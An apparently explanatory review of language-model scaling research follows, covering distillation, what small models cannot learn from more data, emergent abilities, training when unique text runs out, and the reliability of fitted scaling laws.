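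Ardalani and colleagues also estimate that removing exact duplicates, which left 83% of the text, reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 100. Both estimates are extrapolations and deserve caution. Llama 3.1's training compute is about 4,000 times what their largest model would use on their largest number of tokens. Their fit for the deduplicated text gives an irreducible loss of 0.05, compared with 1.82 in the refitted DeepMind law. A loss that low would make web text almost perfectly predictable, which is implausible and suggests that the fit's other constants are unreliable too.

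The more modest findings don't depend on such long extrapolation. The best data set for small models was not always the best for larger ones, so small experiments can lead a developer to choose the wrong text for a large model. Mixing rewritten and original text worked better than using either alone.

Chen and colleagues offer a reason why duplicates matter so much. In over 400 training runs, models improved more slowly on text in which many documents closely resemble one another, because each new document adds less new information. They also attribute some slowing to overtraining. The exponent linking loss to compute fell as training increased to about 50 tokens per parameter, then stayed near 0.052 up to 1,700 tokens per parameter. But like Kaplan and colleagues' law, their formula for this exponent has no irreducible loss, which can make progress appear to slow even when the reducible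 loss keeps falling at the same rate.

### Learning from a larger model

A small model can also learn from a larger one's predictions, a method called *distillation*. In ordinary pretraining, the text provides one correct next token at each step. If a sentence begins "She moved to" and continues with "Paris", the model learns only that "Paris" came next. In distillation, a trained model, the *teacher*, provides probabilities for many possible next tokens, and the small model, the *student*, learns to reproduce them. In the same step, the student also learns that "London" and "Berlin" were likely and that "quickly" was not.

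Google trained every Gemma 3 model by distillation. At each position, the training program sampled 256 tokens from the teacher's probabilities, and the student learned the teacher's distribution over them. Gemma 3 4B's 4 trillion tokens therefore carried more information than the same text would have on its own. Its success is not evidence that 4 trillion tokens of raw text can make up for having fewer parameters, because the teacher had already used its own parameters and training compute to learn from text. The usual estimate of the student's training compute, 6ND, leaves out the compute used to train and run the teacher.

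The Qwen team used distillation after pretraining instead. Their small models trained partly on answers written by larger Qwen3 models, and partly by generating their own answers and learning to match the larger models' probabilities on them. The team found that distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning and took less compute. The scores for the three Qwen3 sizes in the table above therefore reflect some distillation as well as pretraining on 36 trillion tokens. Synthetic pretraining text has a similar effect, since a model trained on another model's explanations benefits from what that model learned.

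However, the teacher does not have to be larger or better than the student. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that weaker teachers still improved stronger students. With 300 billion training tokens, a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters produced a better student than a teacher with 8 billion. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on probabilities instead of single answers, rather than from anything only a large model could have learned. Gemma 3's developers suspect that a weak teacher helps mainly by *regularising* the student (keeping it from fitting its training text too closely). They also suspect that a strong teacher's better predictions matter more in longer training.

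## Are there abilities that more data does not give a small model?

Recalling obscure facts is the clearest example of an ability that more data does not give a small model. The number of facts a model can store grows with its parameter count, and newer training methods have hardly raised that number for a given size. The evidence is weaker for skills such as arithmetic. Small models often fail at rare tasks that larger ones learn from the same text, but making those tasks more common in the training text can fix this. Few experiments have tested whether training a small model on more text makes up for its size.

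### What a floor on the loss implies

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, distinguish two kinds of gap in loss between a small model and a larger, compute-optimal one. They call a gap learnable via data scaling if enough text would close it. If a gap would remain even with unlimited text, closing it takes model scaling, meaning more parameters. The refitted additive law predicts that a model with 35 billion parameters could match the loss of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion, but that the loss of a model with 7 billion would always be at least 0.025 above Chinchilla's. Chinchilla's own loss is lower than Gopher's by about that much, and it scored much higher than Gopher on most tests.

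Huang and colleagues argue that gaps of the second kind must exist because, by their figures, loss falls as N^−0.34 with compute-optimal training and as N^−0.46 with unlimited data. But under the additive law they start from, the two rates must be equal. Unlimited data leaves only the parameter term, and compute-optimal training keeps the data term in a fixed proportion to it, so both reducible losses fall as N^−α. With the refitted constants, the reducible loss after compute-optimal training is about 1.95 times the reducible loss after unlimited data at every model size. The 0.46 may come from a mix-up, since DeepMind's third method gave that figure as the exponent for how the best model size grows with compute.

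The conclusion still holds, because a floor exists whenever the loss after unlimited data depends on model size. But the mistake would affect extrapolations to larger targets. Under the additive law, the floor stays at about one seventh of the target's size. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.46, that share would shrink by almost half with each tenfold increase in the target's size, so small models would become better and better substitutes.

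A floor on the loss also doesn't show that there is any particular ability a small model can't learn. A shortfall of 0.025 could be spread thinly over all text or come from a few tasks that the small model can't do at all. Huang and colleagues studied a much simpler network to find out which is more likely.

### A network with room for N features

The network trains on a mixture of 32 artificial tasks, some common and some rare. In each task, it receives a list of random numbers and must calculate an answer from certain combinations of them, called *features*. Some features affect the answer more than others. All the input passes through a layer of width N, which has room for N features.

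Huang and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest loss keeps the N features with the highest *utility*:

utility = how often the task appears × the feature's weight in that task

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and each has features with weights 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying weight by frequency gives the common task's first four features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A network of width four learns only the common task's four features and nothing about the rare task, although it could learn the rare task well if trained on that alone. A network of width five also learns the rare task's main feature. More data from the same mixture doesn't help the narrower network, because the frequencies stay the same.

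Complex tasks are also at a disadvantage, because their weight is spread over many features, each with low utility. Trained networks followed these predictions closely. Narrow networks did not improve with ten times as much training, while wide ones learned a task that made up only 0.25% of the examples. When the tasks also differed in complexity, utility still predicted which features the network would learn first, but frequency alone no longer did.

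### How common tasks erase rare ones

The ranking by utility predicts which features a small network ends up with, and Huang and colleagues also explain how it loses the others. A training step on a common task changes the parameters only to the extent that the network still makes errors on that task. A wide network soon makes few such errors, so these steps become small and what it learned from a rare example survives until the next rare example. A narrow network keeps making errors on common tasks, and correcting them overwrites what it learned from the rare example.

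In the simplest case, with one neuron and two tasks, G training steps on the common task reduce what the neuron learned from the rare task to about e^(−2ηG) of its original size, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, about 14% is left after 100 steps.

To test this, the researchers withheld a rare task for many training steps, 1,280 in one case, and then put all the missed examples into a single batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Networks of every width retained less of the task after longer gaps, but narrow networks lost far more.

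Forgetting explains only part of the harm, at least in this network. The experiment with gaps changed only the timing of the examples, so it shows that forgetting adds to the harm. But a narrow network that never forgot anything would still have to give up the rare task to reach its lowest loss.

### Planted tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models, with about 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in examples of two tasks that such text was unlikely to contain. For these tasks, they chose 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. One task was to tell whether the first of two tokens had the lower number. The other was to add the two numbers, drop any hundreds and give the token for the result. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, and the models trained on half of them.

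The frequency of planted examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest rate, a 50,000-step run includes about 5,000 examples, enough to cover each training pair once.

Larger models learned the comparison task with less frequent examples than smaller models needed. Only the larger models learned the addition task well enough to solve new pairs, and only when examples were frequent. Solving new pairs means that they had learned the rule and not just memorised the answers. A model also learned less when it saw 100 examples together every 100 batches than when it saw one example in every batch.

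The training updates also fit the interference account. Huang and colleagues measured how closely the update from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the comparison task, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average was below 0.0001 in the 1-billion-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model, it was 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, which masked the signal from the planted examples.

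These experiments don't test whether more text would have helped the small models. Every model trained on the same amount of text, as in the GPT-3 series, so the largest used over 160 times as much compute as the one with 20 million parameters. In the longest runs, that small model had already trained on about 7,000 tokens per parameter, so more text might have helped it little. But the claim that a small model can't learn some tasks even with unlimited data rests mainly on the artificial network. The planted tasks were also arbitrary, so the rest of the text couldn't help the models learn them, whereas a real but rare skill, such as writing in an obscure programming language, has a lot in common with more frequent ones.

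### Making the rare task more common

A developer who knows which rare task matters can add more examples of it instead of building a larger model, as Huang and colleagues suggest. In the two-task example, raising the rare task from 5% to 10% of the data doubles the utility of that task's best feature to 0.10. The width-four network then learns that feature instead of the common task's fourth.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, saw a similar effect in Qwen2.5 models. They reset part of each model and retrained it on news text mixed with exam questions from MMLU. For each mixture they trained 80 copies that differed only in their random starting values. With 5% exam questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they didn't answer in the right format. With 10%, only some learned the format. Above 20%, all 80 did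 at least as well as guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached this level with a much smaller share of exam questions. This experiment mostly measured whether the models learned a format, which is easier than learning the subjects.

Fine-tuning can be seen as an extreme way of making a rare task common in the training data, which helps explain how ALBERT and T0 matched GPT-3 on particular tasks. But if a small model has no spare capacity, improving it on one task makes it worse at others, so a developer can do this for any one rare task but not for all of them at once.

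### Stored facts

Facts are especially hard to fit into fewer parameters, because a model can't work out a stranger's birth date from other facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can hold by training it on invented biographies of up to 20 million people. Each biography gave a randomly chosen birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. Recording these details takes about 48 bits per person, not counting the name.

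After each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, models stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their shape or size. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can store the facts about roughly 4 million of these people. After only 100 appearances, models stored 1 bit per parameter. Showing each fact ten times as often therefore does as much as doubling the model's size, so more data can replace parameters here, but inefficiently. Allen-Zhu and Li think that training beyond 1,000 appearances may add nothing.

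They estimate that, within this limit, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. In practice, most facts appear rarely and among a lot of other text. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Even after 1,000 appearances, they stored slightly less than they had from 100 without the junk. Adding a special marker to the start of every useful passage, much as a web address identifies a page's source, reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. How much a small model remembers therefore depends on how its training text is organised as well as on how much of it there is.

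*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested real models with 1,400 questions, ranging from well-known facts to the research fields of little-cited scientists. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models did hardly better than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, which is not clearly different from zero. The trend on reasoning benchmarks would imply a gain of 1.29 points a month. Developers greatly increased the amount of training text over this period, so more text does not seem to have helped much with obscure facts either.

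Li's test may exaggerate the link with size because it excludes any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. Other results are still consistent with that link. Gemma 3 4B kept up with zero-shot GPT-3 on TriviaQA, which asks about fairly well-known things, but not with the older and larger Gemma 2 27B on SimpleQA. Extra or better text seems to help small models much more with facts that come up often than with other facts.

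### Reading and learning from the prompt

A small model can use a fact given in its input instead of recalling it from training. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared the two abilities by *pruning* (setting some parameters to zero) OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. The table gives the share of parameters they could remove before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value.

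| Ability | Test | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Recalling a fact | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Finding an answer in supplied text | TriviaQA | 50% |
| Finding an answer in supplied text | Natural Questions | 60% |
| Following supplied text that contradicts a known fact | DisentQA | 70% |
| Learning a simple dividing line from 32 examples | Lists of four numbers | 60% |
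| Learning a decision tree from 32 examples | Lists of four numbers | 70% |

In the last two rows, the model had to sort lists of numbers by a rule it could infer only from the prompt, so general knowledge helped little.

Pruned models might behave differently from models that were small from the start, so Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison with separately trained OPT models. Going from 30 to 13 billion parameters lowered fact recall by more than 5%. But when the prompt contained the relevant text, even the 6.7-billion-parameter model stayed within 5% of the largest. All the OPT models trained on the same number of tokens, so the smaller ones kept the ability to use text in the prompt without any extra data.

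The OPT result seems to conflict with GPT-3, whose larger versions often gained more from examples in the prompt. But most of GPT-3's tests also required knowledge of language and the world, and its largest version was 1,400 times the size of its smallest, whereas the OPT models compared differ in size by less than a factor of five. The OPT comparison supports replacing a large model with a moderately smaller one that can look things up, but it provides little evidence about models with a few hundred million parameters.

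### Which gaps close with scale?

If large models gain mainly on rare material, the gap between their performance on common and rare text should eventually narrow. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in 255 models trained on three collections of text, using 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations per model.

The gaps between academic subjects mostly closed. In models trained on openly licensed text, the loss on MMLU humanities questions was 29% higher than on science and technology questions at the smallest budget, but less than 5% higher at the largest. In models trained on one collection of web text, the gap narrowed only from 21% to 12%.

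The loss fell for all varieties of English, but compared with US English, Canadian English caught up slightly, Singaporean English kept pace, and Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind. Varieties from countries with more English speakers online tended to do better. In Huang and colleagues' account, a growing model first improves on common text and only later has room for the rest, which could fit both the narrowing and the widening gaps. These models may have been too small for the rarer varieties to benefit.

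Held and colleagues also varied size and data separately. When they increased model size and kept the amount of text fixed, the gaps between varieties shifted, much as in the main experiment. When they trained a model with 40 million parameters on more text, its performance on all the varieties improved together and the gaps stayed the same. So, at least at this small scale, adding text doesn't have all the effects of adding parameters.

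### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some abilities seem to be absent from small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability *emergent* if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Their examples include three-digit arithmetic, which appeared in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, and WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing on WiC, but PaLM did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters.

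If such jumps are real, small models lack some abilities entirely, and nobody can use their results to predict what a larger model will do. But Wei and colleagues don't treat the thresholds as fixed, and their own examples give reasons to doubt that they are. On MMLU, Gopher rose clearly above guessing only at 280 billion parameters, while Chinchilla did so at 70 billion with about the same training compute. A fine-tuned T5 with only 11 billion parameters also did far better than guessing on WiC.

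Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates many of the jumps. Suppose a model has to get all five digits of an answer right, and its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%. The share of fully correct answers then rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Gradual improvement on each digit looks like a sudden jump because the test gives no partial credit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a pass mark has the same effect, since a score that rises smoothly with scale can flip the result from fail to pass at a single point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and his colleagues found mostly smooth curves once they changed the metric, but accepted that some jumps might be genuine.

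The metric accounts for part of the effect. Wei and colleagues had themselves found that on six of their tasks, the loss was already falling in models that answered no better than chance. But they objected that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where there are no partly right answers for the metric to ignore. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that jumps on modular arithmetic and some translation tasks remain after the metric changes.

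Sudden jumps in ability between model sizes may also be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers longer than any in their training data, using hundreds of random starting points for each size. At many sizes, some models learned the method and others failed, with few in between, and this split remained when they measured a continuous loss instead of exact answers. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model per size sees a jump when one model happens to fail and the next larger one succeeds.

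At least one copy also succeeded at a size well below the size at which most did. One small model's failure is therefore weak evidence that models of that size can't do the task, and most studies of large language models have the budget for only one run per size.

### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

If an ability depends on the loss a model reaches, a small model can gain it from more data, provided the extra data can lower its loss far enough. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text. They tested saved copies on 12 benchmarks and plotted each score against the model's pretraining loss. The three sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model scored about the same as a larger one that had reached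 the same loss with less text. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, gave similar results.

On eight benchmarks, including TriviaQA, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exams and maths word problems in both languages, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the exams, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer instead of the number of right answers. They therefore define emergent abilities by loss instead of size. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer, so it can't be compared with losses from DeepMind's law.

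This is compatible with the account of Huang and colleagues. If models learn features roughly in order of utility, a small model at the end of a long run will have learned much the same features as a large model at the same loss partway through its training, but it can never learn the features that the large model learns last.

However, equal loss does not always mean equal ability. A comparison of encoder-decoder and decoder-only models by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues showed that the models have to share an architecture. Equal loss also no longer implies equal ability after fine-tuning, as Tay and colleagues found when they compared T5 designs. Du and colleagues tested only prompted models that had not been fine-tuned.

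Even without fine-tuning, one of Meta's original LLaMA models was an exception. Early in its training, the 65-billion-parameter version did worse than smaller versions at the same loss. The gap may only be a result of how Meta smoothed its published curves, since Du and colleagues had to read the values off graphs.

A change in the training text can also break the link, because the loss is an average. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a model can lower its loss by improving on easy text or reasoning while getting slightly worse at storing facts. The results of Held and colleagues raise the same problem even when the text is unchanged. If adding parameters changes the gaps between varieties of English but adding tokens doesn't, a small model and a large one with the same average loss will differ on some of those varieties. The 12 benchmarks may be too broad to detect such differences, and they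 don't include facts as obscure as the hardest ones in Li's test.

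## What happens to the trade-off when new text runs out?

Training a smaller model on more data works only while there is unused data. Under the additive law, a model a tenth of GPT-3's size needs about 9 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. A developer with only GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would have to train on them about nine times, and the law counts repeated tokens as new. When the supply of text is fixed, the question becomes how far extra parameters and compute can replace the missing text.

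In small experiments, they have replaced about half the text for a single model and about three quarters for a group of models used together. Whether this holds for models trained on trillions of tokens is unknown.

### What a repeated token is worth

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2023) tests how well repeated text can replace new text. Its models had up to 9 billion parameters and were trained on up to 900 billion tokens, counting repeats. For a fixed amount of compute, up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as new text. Further passes helped less and less, until extra compute added nothing.

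To describe this, they replaced D in the additive law with an effective number of tokens:

D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. The first few repeats count almost as much as new text. After many repeats, the effective amount of data approaches a ceiling of U × (1 + R*) tokens.

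Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted R* to those runs and to new ones of their own. The table shows how much new text a given number of passes would be worth under each value of R*.

| Passes over the text | Muennighoff's runs (R* = 23.8) | Lovelace's runs (R* = 7.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 12.1 | 7.6 |
| 64 | 23.1 | 8.7 |

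Both values support the four-pass rule, but they give very different predictions for heavier repetition. With the first, a model a tenth of GPT-3's size could match GPT-3's predicted loss by going through the same 300 billion tokens about 11 times, while with the second it would fall just short no matter how many passes it made.

### When repetition does harm

According to the effective-data formula, an extra pass can never make a model worse. In reality, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. This *overfitting* sets in sooner for larger models. Lovelace and colleagues measured it in models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, using up to 16 passes, and added a penalty to the additive law:

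L = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R)]^β + P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

In the first three terms, every repeated token counts as new, and the last term is the penalty for overfitting. With the fitted exponents, doubling the number of extra passes multiplies the penalty by 3.2, and doubling the model's size multiplies it by 2.5. This law explained 99% of the variation in loss among runs with repeated text, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula.

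For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the fitted law gives these values:

| Passes | Data term | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.406 | 0 | 1.406 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.033 | 0.810 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.135 | 0.713 |
| 16 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 0.914 |

Eight passes are better than four, but sixteen are worse than either. The four-pass rule also depends on model size. The penalty at four passes is small, at 0.033, but it would be 0.083 for a model twice as large.

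As compute grows and the text stays fixed, the law therefore predicts that the best model will have more parameters and eventually be trained for fewer passes over the text. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model that each of three laws predicted would be best for the same text and compute. The losses below are converted from the perplexities they reported (perplexity is e to the power of the loss).

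| Unique tokens | Training compute | Law used to choose | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | Additive | 280 million | 12 | 3.23 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | Effective data | 500 million | 7 | 3.17 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | Overfitting penalty | 700 million | 5 | 3.13 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | Additive | 390 million | 8 | 2.94 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | Effective data | 550 million | 6 | 2.93 |
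| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | Overfitting penalty | 700 million | 5 | 2.92 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Additive | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

The larger model with fewer passes over the data did better in every comparison, though only narrowly in the second group. With 500 million tokens, doubling compute while following the additive law produced a worse model.

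Muennighoff and colleagues had instead advised training smaller models for more passes. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the earlier study's use of constants from DeepMind's runs in its additive law. With those constants, the law explained only 71% of the variation in loss among Muennighoff's own single-pass runs. Refitting the constants to those runs raised this to 99%. With the refitted constants, the effective-data formula also favours larger models.

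### Spending more compute on the same text

Overfitting depends on the training method as well as on model size. *Weight decay* shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its training text. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1, a value used since GPT-3.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could become with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay, adding parameters hardly helped. A tenfold increase in size lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the number of passes over the data for each.

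They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and passes together for each size. The best weight decay for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual strength. The loss now fell steadily as models grew, following

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions. Kim and colleagues point out that the exponent is about three times DeepMind's, so larger models improve faster. But they also run out of room sooner. At 1.4 billion parameters, the first term is already down to about 0.035, and no further increase in size can lower the loss by more than that.

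Training several models separately and averaging their predictions was a better use of the compute. Three 300-million-parameter models combined this way did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. This may be because each model learns a different subset of the useful patterns in the text.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Text the usual method would need |
|---|---|---|
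| Usual method, best result | 3.75 | 200 million |
| One model, strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 458 million |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | Not given |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 1.03 billion |

The last row gives the paper's headline figure, a 5.17-fold saving in data, which is extrapolated first to infinitely many models and then to infinitely large ones. The models that Kim and colleagues actually trained saved less, 2.09-fold for a single 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3.75-fold for a group of five. The best group also outperformed the best model trained in the usual way by 9% on average across three simple tests of science and common sense.

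Running a group of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one, which removes the advantage of using a small model. Kim and colleagues therefore had a group of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, and trained a new model of that size on a mixture of the generated and original text. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the group and 3.57 for the best single model of the same size trained only on the original text. The new model thus kept 83% of the group's improvement over the best single model, with an eighth of the group's parameters. In this case, extra compute during training replaced both parameters and text.

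Strong weight decay isn't always worth using, however. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient by about 70% but made models worse when they saw each token only once. Stronger weight decay also changes the best model size. With 250 million tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, the best model under their scaling law at the usual strength had 3 billion parameters and made two passes over the data, with a loss of 3.14. At the higher strength, the best model had 1 billion parameters and made six passes, with a loss of 3.01. The advice to use a larger model therefore depends partly on how strong the weight decay is.

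### How much text can a larger model replace?

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a law to models trained with these stronger methods. They used five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with 100 to 400 million unique tokens, and tuned the training settings for each combination. Their SoftQ law is

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

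This is the Skaling law with unique tokens in place of training tokens and one fewer constant to fit, because α links the exponents. Both laws predict that extra text helps larger models more. Xu and colleagues fitted several laws without the 400-million-token runs, then used the laws to predict those runs. SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the additive law.

SoftQ describes the best loss a developer can reach after tuning, so unlike Lovelace's law, it never predicts that a larger model will do worse. As before, the outer power drops out when two models have equal loss, so we can easily calculate how many parameters make up for missing text. Suppose a model with only 100 million unique tokens has to match a 72-million-parameter model.

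| Unique tokens used by the 72-million-parameter model | Parameters needed to match it with 100 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 200 million | 200 million |
| 300 million | 460 million |
| 400 million | 1.2 billion |
| 550 million or more | No size is enough |

Adding parameters can make up for missing text here because the target model is small for the amount of text it has. Adding them to a model that is already large makes up for much less. With 100 million tokens, going from 1.4 billion parameters to infinitely many would lower the loss by 0.03, about as much as adding 9% more text. Doubling the text would lower it by 0.23.

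Xu and colleagues also got more from each pass by training models to predict the next token from both the original text and a copy with some tokens randomly hidden. This made each pass look different, as in T5's training. With 200 to 400 million tokens, the change helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, but with 100 million the figure was only 1.06. The largest benchmark gain, from 45% to 55% on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, is less impressive than it looks because guessing would score about 50%.

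These laws cannot safely be extrapolated to much larger runs. SoftQ's estimate of the irreducible loss is 0.31 when fitted to Xu's runs and 2.44 when fitted to Kim's, and these values differ too much for the constant to mean much. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion unique tokens and predict that their savings will persist with more, but Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, over 20,000 times as many. Lovelace's largest test used 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute.

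Kim's largest models also had far more parameters relative to text than is normal, with seven for every unique token. A developer with 30 trillion tokens would need a model with about 210 trillion parameters to match that ratio. Large developers are more likely to face a milder shortage of text, for which the four-pass rule may be enough.

### How much text is left?

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues predicted that language models would use up high-quality text by 2024. In a 2024 update for Epoch AI, they moved the most likely date to 2028 because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training text than books and papers, and that models can go through the same text several times.

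Villalobos and colleagues start with Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages averaging 7,000 bytes of text each. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures, they estimate that these pages hold 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They expect 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text to be good enough for training, which would leave roughly 50 to 200 trillion unique tokens. Their effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit of training on the same text more than once, so adding that benefit again would count it twice.

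The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in about four years. The 80% interval for when a single training run would use this whole stock of text is 2026 to 2032. Developers could still train other models on the same text afterward.

Overtraining a small model saves compute when the model is run, but it uses up text sooner. If developers train on five times as many tokens as is compute-optimal, Villalobos and colleagues expect them to use the whole stock by 2027. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, but at Llama 3 8B's 1,900 they would be enough for only about 160 billion.

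Developers could respond by making models larger without adding text. Using DeepMind's original law, Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve models as much as using about 100 times more compute with unlimited text, before progress levels off. Under the refitted law, the limit is nearer 60 times. Both figures depend on the additive law. If developers also had to repeat text heavily, the penalty that Lovelace and colleagues measured would lower both figures.

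### Can models write the missing text?

Text written by language models could add to the supply. Like distillation, it can pass on what a model learned from a larger collection of text, but this doesn't help a developer who is training the largest model and has already used all the available text. Synthetic text helps that developer only if it lets the model learn more from the same original text.

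Kim and colleagues used a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens to generate new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on the original and generated text together. The new model clearly outperformed the first and reached a loss of about 3.43, the lowest predicted for a single model of any size trained on the original text alone. Neither model was trained on any other human writing, and no larger model was involved.

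Other researchers have found that models trained on generated text can deteriorate, a problem known as *model collapse*. Kim and colleagues attribute their success to keeping the original text in the mixture, which also helped in Ardalani and colleagues' experiments with rewritten web pages.

Rewriting existing documents is another option. According to Xu and colleagues, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, a 2026 follow-up by Kim's group, found that generating more rephrased versions of documents improved the loss on web text. Rephrasing might also help a model remember facts that appear only a few times, but it can't supply facts missing from the original collection.

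In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues judged that synthetic text had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can often check the answers. Developers have since used it much more widely, including in Qwen3's training text. But that text changed in several ways at once, so Qwen3's results can't be used to work out how many tokens of human writing a token of synthetic text can replace.

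## How reliably do the fitted laws predict larger runs and benchmark scores?

A scaling law can accurately predict the loss of a much larger model if developers train it the same way as the small ones. One forecast came within 0.2% of the true loss at more than 300 times the compute. The laws are less reliable for predicting how far data can replace parameters, because many sets of training runs contain little evidence about it. They are also less reliable for predicting individual benchmark scores, which often change irregularly as models grow.

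### Why runs at one ratio cannot separate size from data

Many developers train all their test models at one tokens-per-parameter ratio, often 20. Those runs show how the loss falls as models and data grow together, but not how much of the fall comes from each. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, work out the consequences. If every run has D = kN, where k is now the fixed ratio, the additive law becomes

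L = E + A/N^α + (B × k^−β)/N^β

Both terms depend on N alone. If the exponents are equal, as they nearly are in the refitted law, the terms merge:

L = E + (A + B × k^−α)/N^α

The runs determine only the sum in brackets, so a smaller B can offset a larger A. If both exponents are 0.35 and every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, the two pairs of constants below fit the runs equally well at every model size. The last two columns give the predicted reducible loss of a 1-billion-parameter model.

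| A | B | 20 tokens per parameter | 2,000 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 573 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Training this model on 100 times as much text lowers its loss by 0.40 if A is 500, but by only 0.11 if A is 1,000. A developer considering overtraining a small model needs to know which value is right, and more runs at 20 tokens per parameter would not help determine it.

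The problem remains even when the exponents differ slightly. Kricheli and colleagues calculate that, with DeepMind's original exponents and runs at a single ratio, the uncertainty in A is about 10,000 times that in the combined coefficient. Laws that link N and D, such as the Skaling law of Videau and colleagues, have the same weakness and one more constant to estimate.

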